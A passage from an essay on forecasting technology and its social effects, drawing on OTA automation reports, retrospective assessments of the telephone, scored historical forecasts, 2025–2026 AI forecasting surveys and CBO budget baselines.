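Martin Jones, who coordinated MITRE's research, tried to follow effects further. *Generating Social Impact Scenarios* (Jones, 1972) traces a chain of nine events from the introduction of man-made fabrics to the election of black officials in northern American cities. It passes through lower cotton sales, lost farm jobs in the South, migration, strained city budgets and the departure of white residents for the suburbs. Jones drew up this chain after the events. An analyst trying to predict it would have had to pick it out from a great many others. Even if each event had a 90 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have had only a 39 per cent chance. The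 chain also leaves out the mechanical cotton picker, which eliminated many of the same jobs.

Jones handled a later example more carefully. He asked what would follow if the government raised the compulsory retirement age for its staff from 70 to 75, and gave each effect a probability, a direction, a strength and a delay. One effect was on technology itself, because older workers would create pressure to redesign equipment, for instance by lowering the steps on buses. The example has 11 interactions, but Jones thought a realistic one might need 100 or more. At four judgements each, that would be at least 400, most about things nobody had measured. Cross-impact analysis, a forecasting method from the same period, is a formal way to combine such judgements.

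### Why OTA had no formula

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) never settled on MITRE's steps or any other fixed procedure. OTA's *Technology Assessment in Business and Government* (1977) summarizes hearings at which companies such as Monsanto and General Motors described their own assessments. It concludes that the work is more art than science and that analysts should tailor each study to the people who will use it. In *Technology Assessment* (1994), Blair, then an OTA assistant director, reported a consensus that nobody could reduce the work to a formula.

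According to Blair, a typical assessment took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000, excluding overhead. A project team worked with an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, held workshops, and sent its drafts to up to a hundred reviewers. OTA did not ask the panel to agree. Its reports set out what Congress could do and what would probably follow from each choice, but seldom recommended a policy.

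OTA's forecasting record is hard to measure. The office produced about 750 reports and papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, but nobody seems to have scored their forecasts systematically. Anyone who tried would have to discard many of the forecasts, because they describe what would follow from a choice Congress never made.

The closure of OTA does not settle the matter either. Critics complained that its reports took too long and that some were biased. But in 1995, when Congress was cutting government generally, they mainly argued that other organisations could do the same work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, later took on part of that work and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

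### Robots and machine tools

Two OTA reports from the 1980s allow a rough check. Both discuss workplace computer technology, its adoption and its effect on jobs, and most of the dates they mention have passed. Two reports are too few to show how accurate OTA was in general.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984) covers robots, computer-aided design, computer-controlled machine tools and systems that combine them. OTA used experts' estimates of when engineers would solve problems such as three-dimensional vision in cluttered surroundings. For each problem, it distinguished a laboratory solution, the first commercial application, and a solution that factories could easily obtain and install with little custom engineering. These estimates are close to a pure capability forecast, since even the last stage concerns what factories could buy, whether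 or not they bought it.

OTA expected many important advances in the 1990s, but thought factories without production workers would remain a remote possibility for at least 10 to 15 years. That was broadly right, as American manufacturers still employed about twelve million production workers in 1999.

*Computerized Manufacturing Automation* describes tools that were good enough for most near-term purposes but that manufacturers had only begun to use. The equipment was complex and lacked standard programming languages, and many companies were short of capital or expertise, or disliked reorganising. OTA expected use to grow faster but to remain "relatively limited" for the rest of the decade.

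In a 1988 Census Bureau survey of plants in metalworking, machinery and related industries, about 40 per cent used computer-aided design and about as many used computer-controlled machine tools, but only around one in ten used robots. OTA's phrase describes the use of robots better than the use of design software, though it is vague enough to fit almost any figure below half.

OTA also predicted that automation would not cause a massive change in national employment during the 1980s, although it expected trouble in regions that depended on metalworking. American manufacturing employed about 18 million people in 1984 and in 1989, while the national unemployment rate fell from 7.5 to 5.3 per cent. These figures fit the forecast but do little to confirm its reasoning, because the whole economy was growing. OTA thought that the volume of production affected jobs more than technology did. The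 forecast also looked only about six years ahead, which left little time for the public's reaction to affect the machines.

For the longer term, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) called the possible effect on the number and kind of jobs "enormous". It expected demand to rise for engineers, technicians and mechanics, and to fall for most craft workers, machine operators, labourers and clerks, but it did not say by how much or by when. Events could have contradicted the forecasts for particular occupations, but "enormous" is almost impossible to disprove without a number or a date. In a later report on displaced workers, OTA treated trade and technology together as causes of lost jobs. Manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million in 2000 to under 12 million in 2010, but imports caused part of the decline.

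### Computers in the office

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985) predicted that small computers would spread, software would become easier to use, machines would join networks, and offices would record more data at its source instead of retyping it later. All of this had happened by 2000.

OTA thought offices might adopt the technology faster than people had adopted many earlier technologies, because companies could buy it a little at a time. The share of American workers who used a computer at work rose from about a quarter in 1984 to about half in 1997. The electric motor's share of factory power had risen faster, from 25 to 55 per cent in ten years.

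OTA concluded in the study that growth in office employment would slow and might turn into decline during the 1990s. Some economists disagreed because they thought predictions of fewer clerical jobs relied on exaggerated claims about the machines. In the government's household survey, clerical and administrative jobs rose from about 16 million in 1983 to almost 19 million in 2000, with little growth after 1990. The number of secretaries fell by about a third, while managerial and professional jobs, many of them in offices, grew by about 70 per cent. OTA's expectation was roughly right for clerical work but probably wrong for offices as a whole.

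Porter (1987), in *A Two-Factor Model of the Effects of Office Automation on Employment*, helps to explain why the direction was so hard to predict. Porter had worked on the office study as a contractor. Automation lets people do a given amount of work with less labour, but it also tends to increase the amount of work, because organisations that can handle more information find more to do with it. In outline,

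jobs = amount of work ÷ work done per person

Suppose work per person grows by 3 per cent a year for 15 years. If total work grows by 2.5 per cent a year, offices end up with 7 per cent fewer jobs. If it grows by 3.5 per cent, they have almost 8 per cent more. A forecaster could therefore predict exactly how much the machines would help each worker and still not know whether the number of jobs would rise or fall. Porter questioned experts in several rounds, using the Delphi method, and forecast a modest decline in jobs.

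In this study, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) assumed that how people used a technology would affect how it developed. In its model, an organisation first uses a new technology to do its old work more efficiently, then reorganises to make better use of it, and later finds new things to do with it. Users' demands then influence how manufacturers develop the next version. OTA expected this influence to be strong for a decade or more, because many manufacturers were competing for the same customers. But the model was only a diagram and didn't estimate the strength of this feedback, so OTA could not use it to tell whether any forecast date should be earlier or later.

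### The telephone in hindsight

Vary Coates, who directed the office study, had earlier used the same model to study the submarine telegraph long after its introduction. The best-known example of this kind of work, called retrospective technology assessment, is *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), in which the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool compared predictions made about the telephone between 1876 and 1940 with what happened. The predictions covered the telephone system itself and its effects on such things as crime, farm life and the shape of cities.

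Pool found that the best forecasters understood both the technology and the market. In 1878, when most telephones still connected just two places, Alexander Graham Bell told investors about a network that would link homes, shops and factories through central offices, and eventually cities. His rival Elisha Gray understood the device about as well, but at first saw little commercial value in it and concentrated on improving the telegraph.

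Indirect effects were harder to predict because the same technology could produce opposite ones. The telephone helped companies put their offices in city-centre skyscrapers, far from their factories, because they no longer needed a messenger for every message. It later helped people and businesses move to the suburbs. Predictions of crowded cities and of scattered ones could both have seemed right, depending on the decade.

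Pool's results are evidence against having engineers assess the technology first and asking about customers afterwards. To foresee a national network, Bell had to both know that a copper wire could carry a voice and judge who would pay to use it. That judgement also affected later capability, because engineers developed better switchboards and long-distance lines for the customers the company expected.

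But the comparison is not entirely fair. Bell and his colleagues could also build what they had predicted, which most forecasters cannot do. A successful company's papers are more likely to survive than a failed inventor's, and Pool already knew the outcome when he judged which predictions were good.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge was more pessimistic about forecasting. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that governments can change a new technology cheaply, but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they can see the effects, people depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from unsealed roads.

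In an invented example, privacy protections for a computer network cost $1 million at the design stage and $20 million once thousands of offices rely on it. If the chance that the network will need them is 3 per cent, waiting costs $0.6 million on average and looks like the better choice. If the chance is 10 per cent, waiting costs $2 million on average, and acting at once is cheaper. A regulator therefore has to tell a 3 per cent risk from a 10 per cent one at the design stage, when she knows least about how people will use the network.

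Collingridge did not think better forecasts would solve this. He advised governments to prefer technologies they could correct later, keep alternatives available, and look for signs that a decision had been wrong. A government that follows this advice can still use a capability forecast to estimate how much time remains before change becomes expensive.

However, control is sometimes delayed even when people foresee the harm. O'Neill warned in 1971, when computer networks were still small, that without safeguards people should expect serious abuses of their privacy. Congress passed a Privacy Act three years later, but it covered federal agencies' records and not those of most companies. Members of Congress had some warning of the harm while it was still fairly easy to act, but they did only part of what they could have done.

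### Studying technology and society together

Constructive technology assessment tries to influence a technology while its developers are still designing it. *Technology assessment*, an overview in the journal *Impact Assessment*, credits Arie Rip and colleagues with starting this approach. They reject the idea that technology follows a fixed course and try to adjust its development to social and political priorities.

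In *The Past and Future of Constructive Technology Assessment* (1997), Johan Schot and Rip describe several ways to do this. A government can set a standard that no existing product meets, which forces developers to invent one that does. It can protect a promising technology in a small market where makers and users learn from each other. Or someone can bring developers, users and critics together before the design is final. Schot and Rip argue that all these people help produce a technology's effects, so an analyst can't work them out from the design alone.

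In 1990 California required large carmakers to make 2 per cent of the cars they offered in the state emission-free by 1998, and 10 per cent by 2003. Carmakers responded by investing in batteries and producing new electric models, but in 1996 the state dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002. Anyone forecasting how good electric cars would be in 2000 had to estimate how firmly California would stick to its rule.

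David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed making this work part of research in *Real-Time Technology Assessment* (2002). Social scientists would work alongside natural scientists from the start of a research programme. They would study similar technologies from the past, map current research, follow what researchers and the public thought about it, and help people discuss possible futures and the choices that could lead to them.

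Both approaches assume that π₂₁, the effect of consequences on later capability, is not zero. Their supporters try to make that effect happen earlier and on purpose by letting developers respond to likely consequences before the product exists.

Critics can object that this gives up on prediction. A health minister deciding how many radiologists to train needs to know when AI will probably be able to read scans, and she can't get a date from a discussion of what patients and doctors value. It is also hard to tell whether assessors understood a technology if they made no forecast that anyone can check. Supporters reply that single confident forecasts of social effects have often failed, and that it is safer to prepare for several futures. That is a good argument against relying on one forecast, but a weaker one against using probabilities, because workshop organisers can't cover every possible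 future and have to judge which ones are likely enough to discuss.

Most of the evidence for these approaches is about how researchers behave. From 2005, Guston and his colleagues used real-time assessment at a centre for nanotechnology and society at Arizona State University, with money from the National Science Foundation. Related projects placed social scientists in laboratories, where their questions led some researchers to change the materials they used or how they handled waste.

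These changes to technical work were real but small, and the people who reported them had usually taken part. Nobody seems to have compared similar technologies developed with and without such an assessment, so it is unclear whether the assessments made the finished products safer or delayed them. Nanotechnology never met the kind of public opposition that genetically modified crops met in Europe. Early discussion may have helped, or there might have been little opposition anyway.

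## Which is harder to forecast, capability or consequences?

Technology assessors rarely scored their own forecasts, but other researchers have scored long lists of old predictions. Their results bear on the belief that capability is easier to forecast than consequences, which is a common reason for forecasting capability first.

### Predictions made between 1890 and 2000

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked Americans' predictions of new technologies and their effects against what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technologies. Specialists in a field predicted no better than other people, which weakens one argument for forecasting capabilities and consequences separately, that it lets specialists forecast the part they understand.

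Other scored lists mix forecasts of invention with forecasts of use. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each one on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to a baffling one. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 per cent had average ratings good enough to count as accurate. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 per cent to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident.

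One of the four best-rated forecasts, "pervasive business use of computers", is about adoption. One of the four worst, human hibernation, failed because nobody learned how to do it. But the experts also gave very low marks to the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining, although the Soviet Union had made a reservoir that way in 1965. Engineers had the capability, but governments mostly decided against using it. So the 45 per cent figure doesn't show whether Kahn and Wiener misjudged technology or society.

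Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than half in any other field. He suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its capabilities had risen and its costs had fallen steadily for years before 1967.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) deliberately judged forecasts by whether the technology existed, not by how widely it was used. Ten senior US Army scientists scored 81 statements about the military technology of 2020, written in the 1990s by authors who included a novelist, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A statement was entirely true if anyone in the world had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or started using it, even experimentally. Armies often wait for a war before they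 buy new weapons, so Kott and Perconti thought that wide use would reflect politics more than technology. They concluded that forecasters should treat a technology and its wide use separately.

The average score was 0.76. Information technology again scored highest, with 0.87 for sensors, command systems and electronic warfare, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Weapons aimed at visible targets scored only 0.50, but four of the nine statements in that group form two pairs of near-opposites. For example, one is that aircraft will carry powerful lasers, and another is that they won't.

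These scores probably overstate the forecasters' accuracy, because Kott and Perconti dropped vague predictions and did not count technologies that nobody had foreseen. They also left out the forecasters' predictions about how armies would fight, so their study can't show whether those were harder to get right. Politics may also have influenced the capabilities. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan created heavy demand for drones and robots, which probably helped some of the predictions come true.

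The scoring rule can matter as much as the subject. The table adds two studies that Kott and Perconti summarise.

| Forecasts | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 innovations, from 1967 for 2000 | Experts on average called it at least a good prediction that had come true | 45% |
| 81 military technologies, from the 1990s for 2020 | A working system existed by 2020, with part marks allowed | 76% |
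| Technology forecasts 11 or more years ahead | The event came within 30% of the forecast period, early or late | 14% |
| 18 developments in mental health care, from 1981 for 2011 | The event happened, or failed to happen, as predicted | 72% |

Suppose a forecaster in 2000 predicted a new device for 2020. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, she was right if it appeared at any time up to 2020, even in 2003. Under the rule that produced the 14 per cent figure, she was right only if it appeared between 2014 and 2026. A forecaster who is good at predicting what will exist may still be poor at predicting when, and an AI timeline is a forecast of when. Mullins reports in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, so she could not correct her timing errors by shifting all her dates in one direction.

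The mental health forecasts did about as well as the military ones, although laws and budgets affect health care at least as much as inventions do. But there were only 18 forecasts, and someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more right about one time in twenty. Kott and Perconti also cite TechCast, a forecasting project that predicted when technologies would reach 30 per cent adoption in industrialised countries. Its ten-year forecasts were typically wrong by only one to three years. This suggests people can forecast adoption fairly well when they define it precisely, though TechCast relied on experts' opinions to decide when a technology had reached 30 per cent.

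### What 421 people expected of AI in 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the online publication AI Digest about how AI would change during the year. Epoch AI describes most of them as fairly junior, with some experience in AI. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

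The first five rows of the table are benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. The last column shows the change the median forecaster expected divided by the change that occurred, so 1 is a perfect forecast and 0.5 means the forecaster expected half the actual change.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Actual | Expected change ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.9 |
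| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.6 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.4 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | about 9 |

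The forecasters were closer on the benchmarks than on revenue or public opinion, but part of the revenue error came from the survey itself. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $22 billion, 28 per cent below the actual $30.4 billion. The worst capability forecast, for Cybench, was 24 per cent too low, so correcting the starting figure removes most of the difference between it and the revenue forecast.

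According to Epoch AI, many respondents who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple, which would have taken it to $19.2 billion at most. It grew about 4.8-fold. Forecasts of revenue can also miss by much more than forecasts of benchmark scores, because revenue has no upper limit and a benchmark score can't pass 100 per cent.

The error in forecasting public opinion looks enormous in the last column because opinion hardly moved. In a poll of 1,000 people, the actual rise would be about two more people naming technology, and the forecast rise about 15. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters just picked a small round number.

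Some of the capability forecasts also depended on guesses about how companies would behave. Many respondents thought a high Cybench score would look dangerous and attract scrutiny, so they expected laboratories to avoid publishing one. They were predicting a social response to the capability as well as the capability itself. Forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Nobody could score the question about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category in April.

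The near-perfect RE-Bench result was partly luck. It comes from a single model on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher.

The survey had only two questions about consequences, on revenue and public opinion, which is too few to show much about consequences in general. A year is also too short for most of society's reactions to affect the laboratories. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, so a year of benchmark scores did not favour either view.

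### When capability forecasts miss

Forecasts of AI benchmarks have sometimes been much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad when one did in July 2025. Across four AI tests, including the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

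The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Engineers knew how to build the machines, but few customers would pay for them, so this was mostly a failure to forecast adoption. Both groups also underestimated the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which is closer to a capability. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and on those, individual forecasters did no better than a simple extension of past trends.

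Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) have also underestimated AI's ability to write code. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best system would score 14 per cent on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the 2026 forecast amounted to about two correct answers and GPT-5.2 gave five. The sample is small, but the panel has since made a similar error. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours before that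 survey closed.

People who follow AI full time have also underestimated its progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher writes that software forecasts made on 14 January 2026 looked much too conservative a month later. The AI Futures Project found that AI coding had improved faster than its forecasters expected in early 2026.

The annual State of AI Report (2026) grades its own one-year predictions, with half marks for partial successes. Its predictions from 2018 to 2024 scored 75 per cent on what companies would do, 63 per cent on research, and 38 per cent each on investment and geopolitics. The highest and lowest scores were therefore both for predictions about consequences. However, the scores are self-assigned and the samples are tiny, with only four predictions each on investment and geopolitics. The report attributes most of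 its misses to timing. In 2018, for instance, it predicted that access to Asian chip makers would become part of the American trade dispute with China within a year. This did happen, but it took longer than a year.

These records don't show that capability is always easier to forecast than consequences. Wise's comparison suggests that it is easier, as does the 2025 survey to a lesser extent. But forecasters underestimated AI's performance at the Olympiad at least as badly as AI revenue, and they forecast adoption well when TechCast gave them a clear threshold. A steady trend in the data seems to help with both kinds of forecast as long as the trend continues.

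### Economists and the three scenarios

Nobody can yet score long-term forecasts of AI's economic effects, but researchers can ask forecasters whether they are unsure about AI's capabilities or about the effects of those capabilities. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Everyone gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030, much as in LEAP. They then forecast the economy in 2030 and 2050, first unconditionally and then assuming each scenario came true.

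The economists gave an average probability of 14 per cent to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2050 were still within the range of American history.

| Outcome in the United States | Recent value | 2050, unconditional | 2050, after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
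| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Those who worked in AI expected growth of 5.3 per cent after rapid progress. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation under the rapid scenario, about 10 million workers, to AI. They add that worlds with rapid and slow AI progress would probably differ in other ways too, so the gap between the scenarios isn't due to AI alone. For example, faster progress might have required a richer or more peaceful world.

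Tom Cunningham, an economist, argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. To test this, Karger and colleagues used the law of total variance. If Y is an outcome such as growth and S is the scenario, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the average spread of forecasts within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' average forecasts. Each term splits into individual economists' uncertainty and disagreement between economists, giving four parts that add up to 100 per cent.

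| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An economist's own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| An economist's own uncertainty between scenarios | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
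| Disagreement between scenarios | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect the economy accounts for 16.1 per cent of the variance, and disagreement about the level of AI accounts for 0.3 per cent. Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty, which remained even when they were told which AI scenario to assume. Knowing the scenario in advance would reduce the variance by only about 5 per cent and the typical error by about 3 per cent.

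The 0.3 per cent is so low partly because of who answered. The middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of about 7 to 20 per cent, and their median growth forecast for 2030 was less than a percentage point higher under rapid progress. An economist at 20 per cent would therefore forecast only about 0.1 percentage points more growth than one at 7 per cent. Cunningham's claim could still hold for public arguments between people who think transformative AI is almost certain and people who think it is almost impossible. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may lack the most extreme views.

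The method also counts some disagreement about capability as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios for these calculations, even though economists disagreed most about how likely the slow one was, with the middle half giving it a probability from 17 to 60 per cent. This matters little for growth in 2030, because the median forecasts were 2.0 per cent after slow progress and 2.6 per cent after moderate progress. Moving 43 percentage points of probability from one scenario to the other therefore changes the growth forecast by about a quarter of a percentage point.

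Disagreement about AI progress could matter more for the 2050 forecasts, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030. Two economists who assume the same scenario may still disagree about the next twenty years of progress. The calculation counts this as disagreement within a scenario, so some of the 39.7 per cent for participation in 2050 may come from different views of future AI rather than of the labour market. A survey that also described AI in 2040 could separate the two.

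In February 2026, LEAP's panellists gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' respondents had, but made almost the same economic forecasts. This suggests that many experts would not change their economic forecasts much if they became more optimistic about AI, though it doesn't show that those forecasts would be right.

### Two groups who agreed about AI but not about society

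A small pilot study in 2025 found a similar pattern. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting, and ten superforecasters, how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. They defined this as effective compute growing in two years by the same factor or more as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median forecast was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent.

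The researchers then asked everyone to suppose that AI systems could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The medians moved to 20.5 and 18 per cent, so assuming this observable result removed most of the disagreement about progress.

The two groups still disagreed about the effects on society. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of covid and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18 per cent for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that progress had become three or ten times as fast.

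Part of that gap may still have come from disagreement about capability. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. The study had eighteen participants, and some of their answers differed by factors of thousands, so a larger study could easily produce different medians.

### Methods, applications and adoption

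In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why effects might be hard to infer from capabilities. They distinguish AI methods, such as a better way to train language models, from the applications that companies build with them and from the adoption of those applications. Methods can improve within months. Applications take longer because a product has to work reliably in messy conditions. Adoption is slower still because people and organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did.

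This supports forecasting methods and adoption separately. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers often need real-world use to make an application reliable. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, had to learn from each stage of testing on public roads before they could safely expand to the next. If they are right, a forecaster can't say when a reliable application will exist without forecasting how widely people will use earlier versions.

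Critics reply that AI may not need a separate application for each job. A lawyer can paste a contract into a chatbot on the day a better model comes out. Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project made a similar argument in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), noting that professionals were already using chatbots in high-stakes work. And if AI's largest effect is on AI research, only a few laboratories have to adopt it.

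AI revenue growth in 2025 supports the critics, because even forecasters who expected very rapid AI progress underestimated how much customers would pay. It is weaker evidence about the whole economy, since revenue can grow quickly when a small number of programmers spend heavily. Karger and colleagues report that Americans used generative AI in an estimated 3.35 per cent of working hours in 2024. The median economist in their study expected this share to reach about 10 per cent by 2030, and only 24 per cent even if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at most tasks.

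### Measuring the same AI in real work

Forecasters can get consequences wrong even when they know which AI systems people will use. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The models were already available for anyone to try. Economists predicted that AI would reduce the time needed by 39 per cent, and machine-learning experts predicted 38 per cent, but the developers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI.

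One small trial with unusually experienced developers can't show how AI affected programmers in general, and the result soon went out of date. In METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less. Both estimates had margins of error wide enough to include no effect, but they probably understate the time saved, because some developers avoided working without AI.

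Benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to what AI can do in real work. As Epoch AI points out, the tasks in RE-Bench give clear feedback and seldom involve several jobs at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. So a model could do well on the benchmark without being able to automate that research.

Suppose two models had the same benchmark scores, but one did much better when the same people gave both the same real work. The models would differ in capability, meaning what a competent user could get them to do, rather than in adoption, and the benchmark scores would not have revealed the difference. Most of the successful capability forecasts in the 2025 survey were of benchmark scores. Someone who could predict those scores perfectly would still have to work out what score an AI system needs before it can handle an insurance claim as well as a competent handler.

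## How can a forecast allow for feedback?

Budget analysts and climate scientists have also made separate forecasts for decades of things they know affect each other. Some of their methods for limiting the resulting errors would work for AI forecasts.

### Budgets under current law

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects spending, revenue and deficits for the US Congress. Its main projection, the baseline, assumes that tax and spending laws will stay much as they are. CBO stresses in its *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* that it does not intend the baseline as a prediction.

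Such a forecast is useful to Congress, which measures a bill's cost against the baseline. If CBO thought a $100 billion tax cut had an even chance of passing and put half of it in the baseline, the bill would appear to cost only $50 billion. A legislator deciding whether to cap training compute likewise needs to know what AI developers would achieve without a cap.

The assumption of unchanged policy can fail within weeks. CBO's January 2025 baseline held tariffs at their 17 January level, three days before President Trump took office and began raising them. CBO (2026) reported that revenue for the year was $203 billion higher than projected, and that customs duties explained about half of the difference. Excluding customs duties, the deficit was only $13 billion larger than projected, out of almost $2 trillion. The error was this small partly by luck, because CBO had underestimated other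 revenue by $89 billion and spending by $102 billion, which nearly cancelled out.

A year later, the same assumption caused an error in the other direction. The February 2026 baseline, summarised in CBO (2026), reflected trade policy as of 20 November 2025. The Supreme Court then struck down many of the tariffs, and tariff revenue fell about $250 billion short. CBO raised its estimate of the 2026 deficit from $1.9 trillion to $2.1 trillion, according to *12-Month Rolling Deficit is $1.9 Trillion in July 2026* (2026) by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for smaller deficits.

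When CBO updates its baseline, it sorts the changes into three kinds. Legislative changes come from new laws, economic changes from factors like growth and interest rates, and technical changes from everything else. The table, based on CRFB's *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), shows why projected deficits for 2026 to 2035 rose between January 2025 and February 2026.

| Kind of change | Effect on ten-year deficit |
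|---|---|
| Legislative | +$3.4 trillion |
| Economic | +$0.7 trillion |
| Technical | −$2.7 trillion |
| Total | +$1.4 trillion |

The technical changes include $4.2 trillion of extra revenue, mainly from tariffs. The President raised these without a new law, so CBO did not count them as legislative, and a reader could mistake the effect of a policy decision for the effect of better data. When CRFB grouped the changes by cause instead, and included their effects on the economy and on interest payments, government decisions added about $2 trillion to deficits and everything else subtracted about $0.6 trillion.

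Someone forecasting AI progress who sorted their errors into law, money and technology would have the same difficulty. If a cap on compute frightened investors, and developers then ran fewer experiments, the forecaster could put the lost progress under any of the three headings.

New laws have also changed CBO's projections greatly in other years. Between May 2022 and May 2023, they accounted for $1.5 trillion of a $3.3 trillion rise in projected deficits, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *The US Fiscal Outlook Has Gotten Worse Over the Past Year* (2023). By comparison, the four less favourable economic scenarios in CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* would each add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits over ten years. Someone who took those scenarios as the full range of uncertainty would miss the larger risk that Congress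 changes the law.

When it is unclear whether an agency will act, CBO typically counts half of the possible effect rather than holding everything fixed, its director explained in a letter to Congress (CBO, 2007). For example, CBO's *An Update to the Budget and Economic Outlook*, from June 2024, included $58 billion over ten years for a proposed Medicaid rule, which was half the rule's estimated cost. That figure would be wrong whether the agency adopted the whole rule or dropped it, but counting half might be right on average over many such rules.

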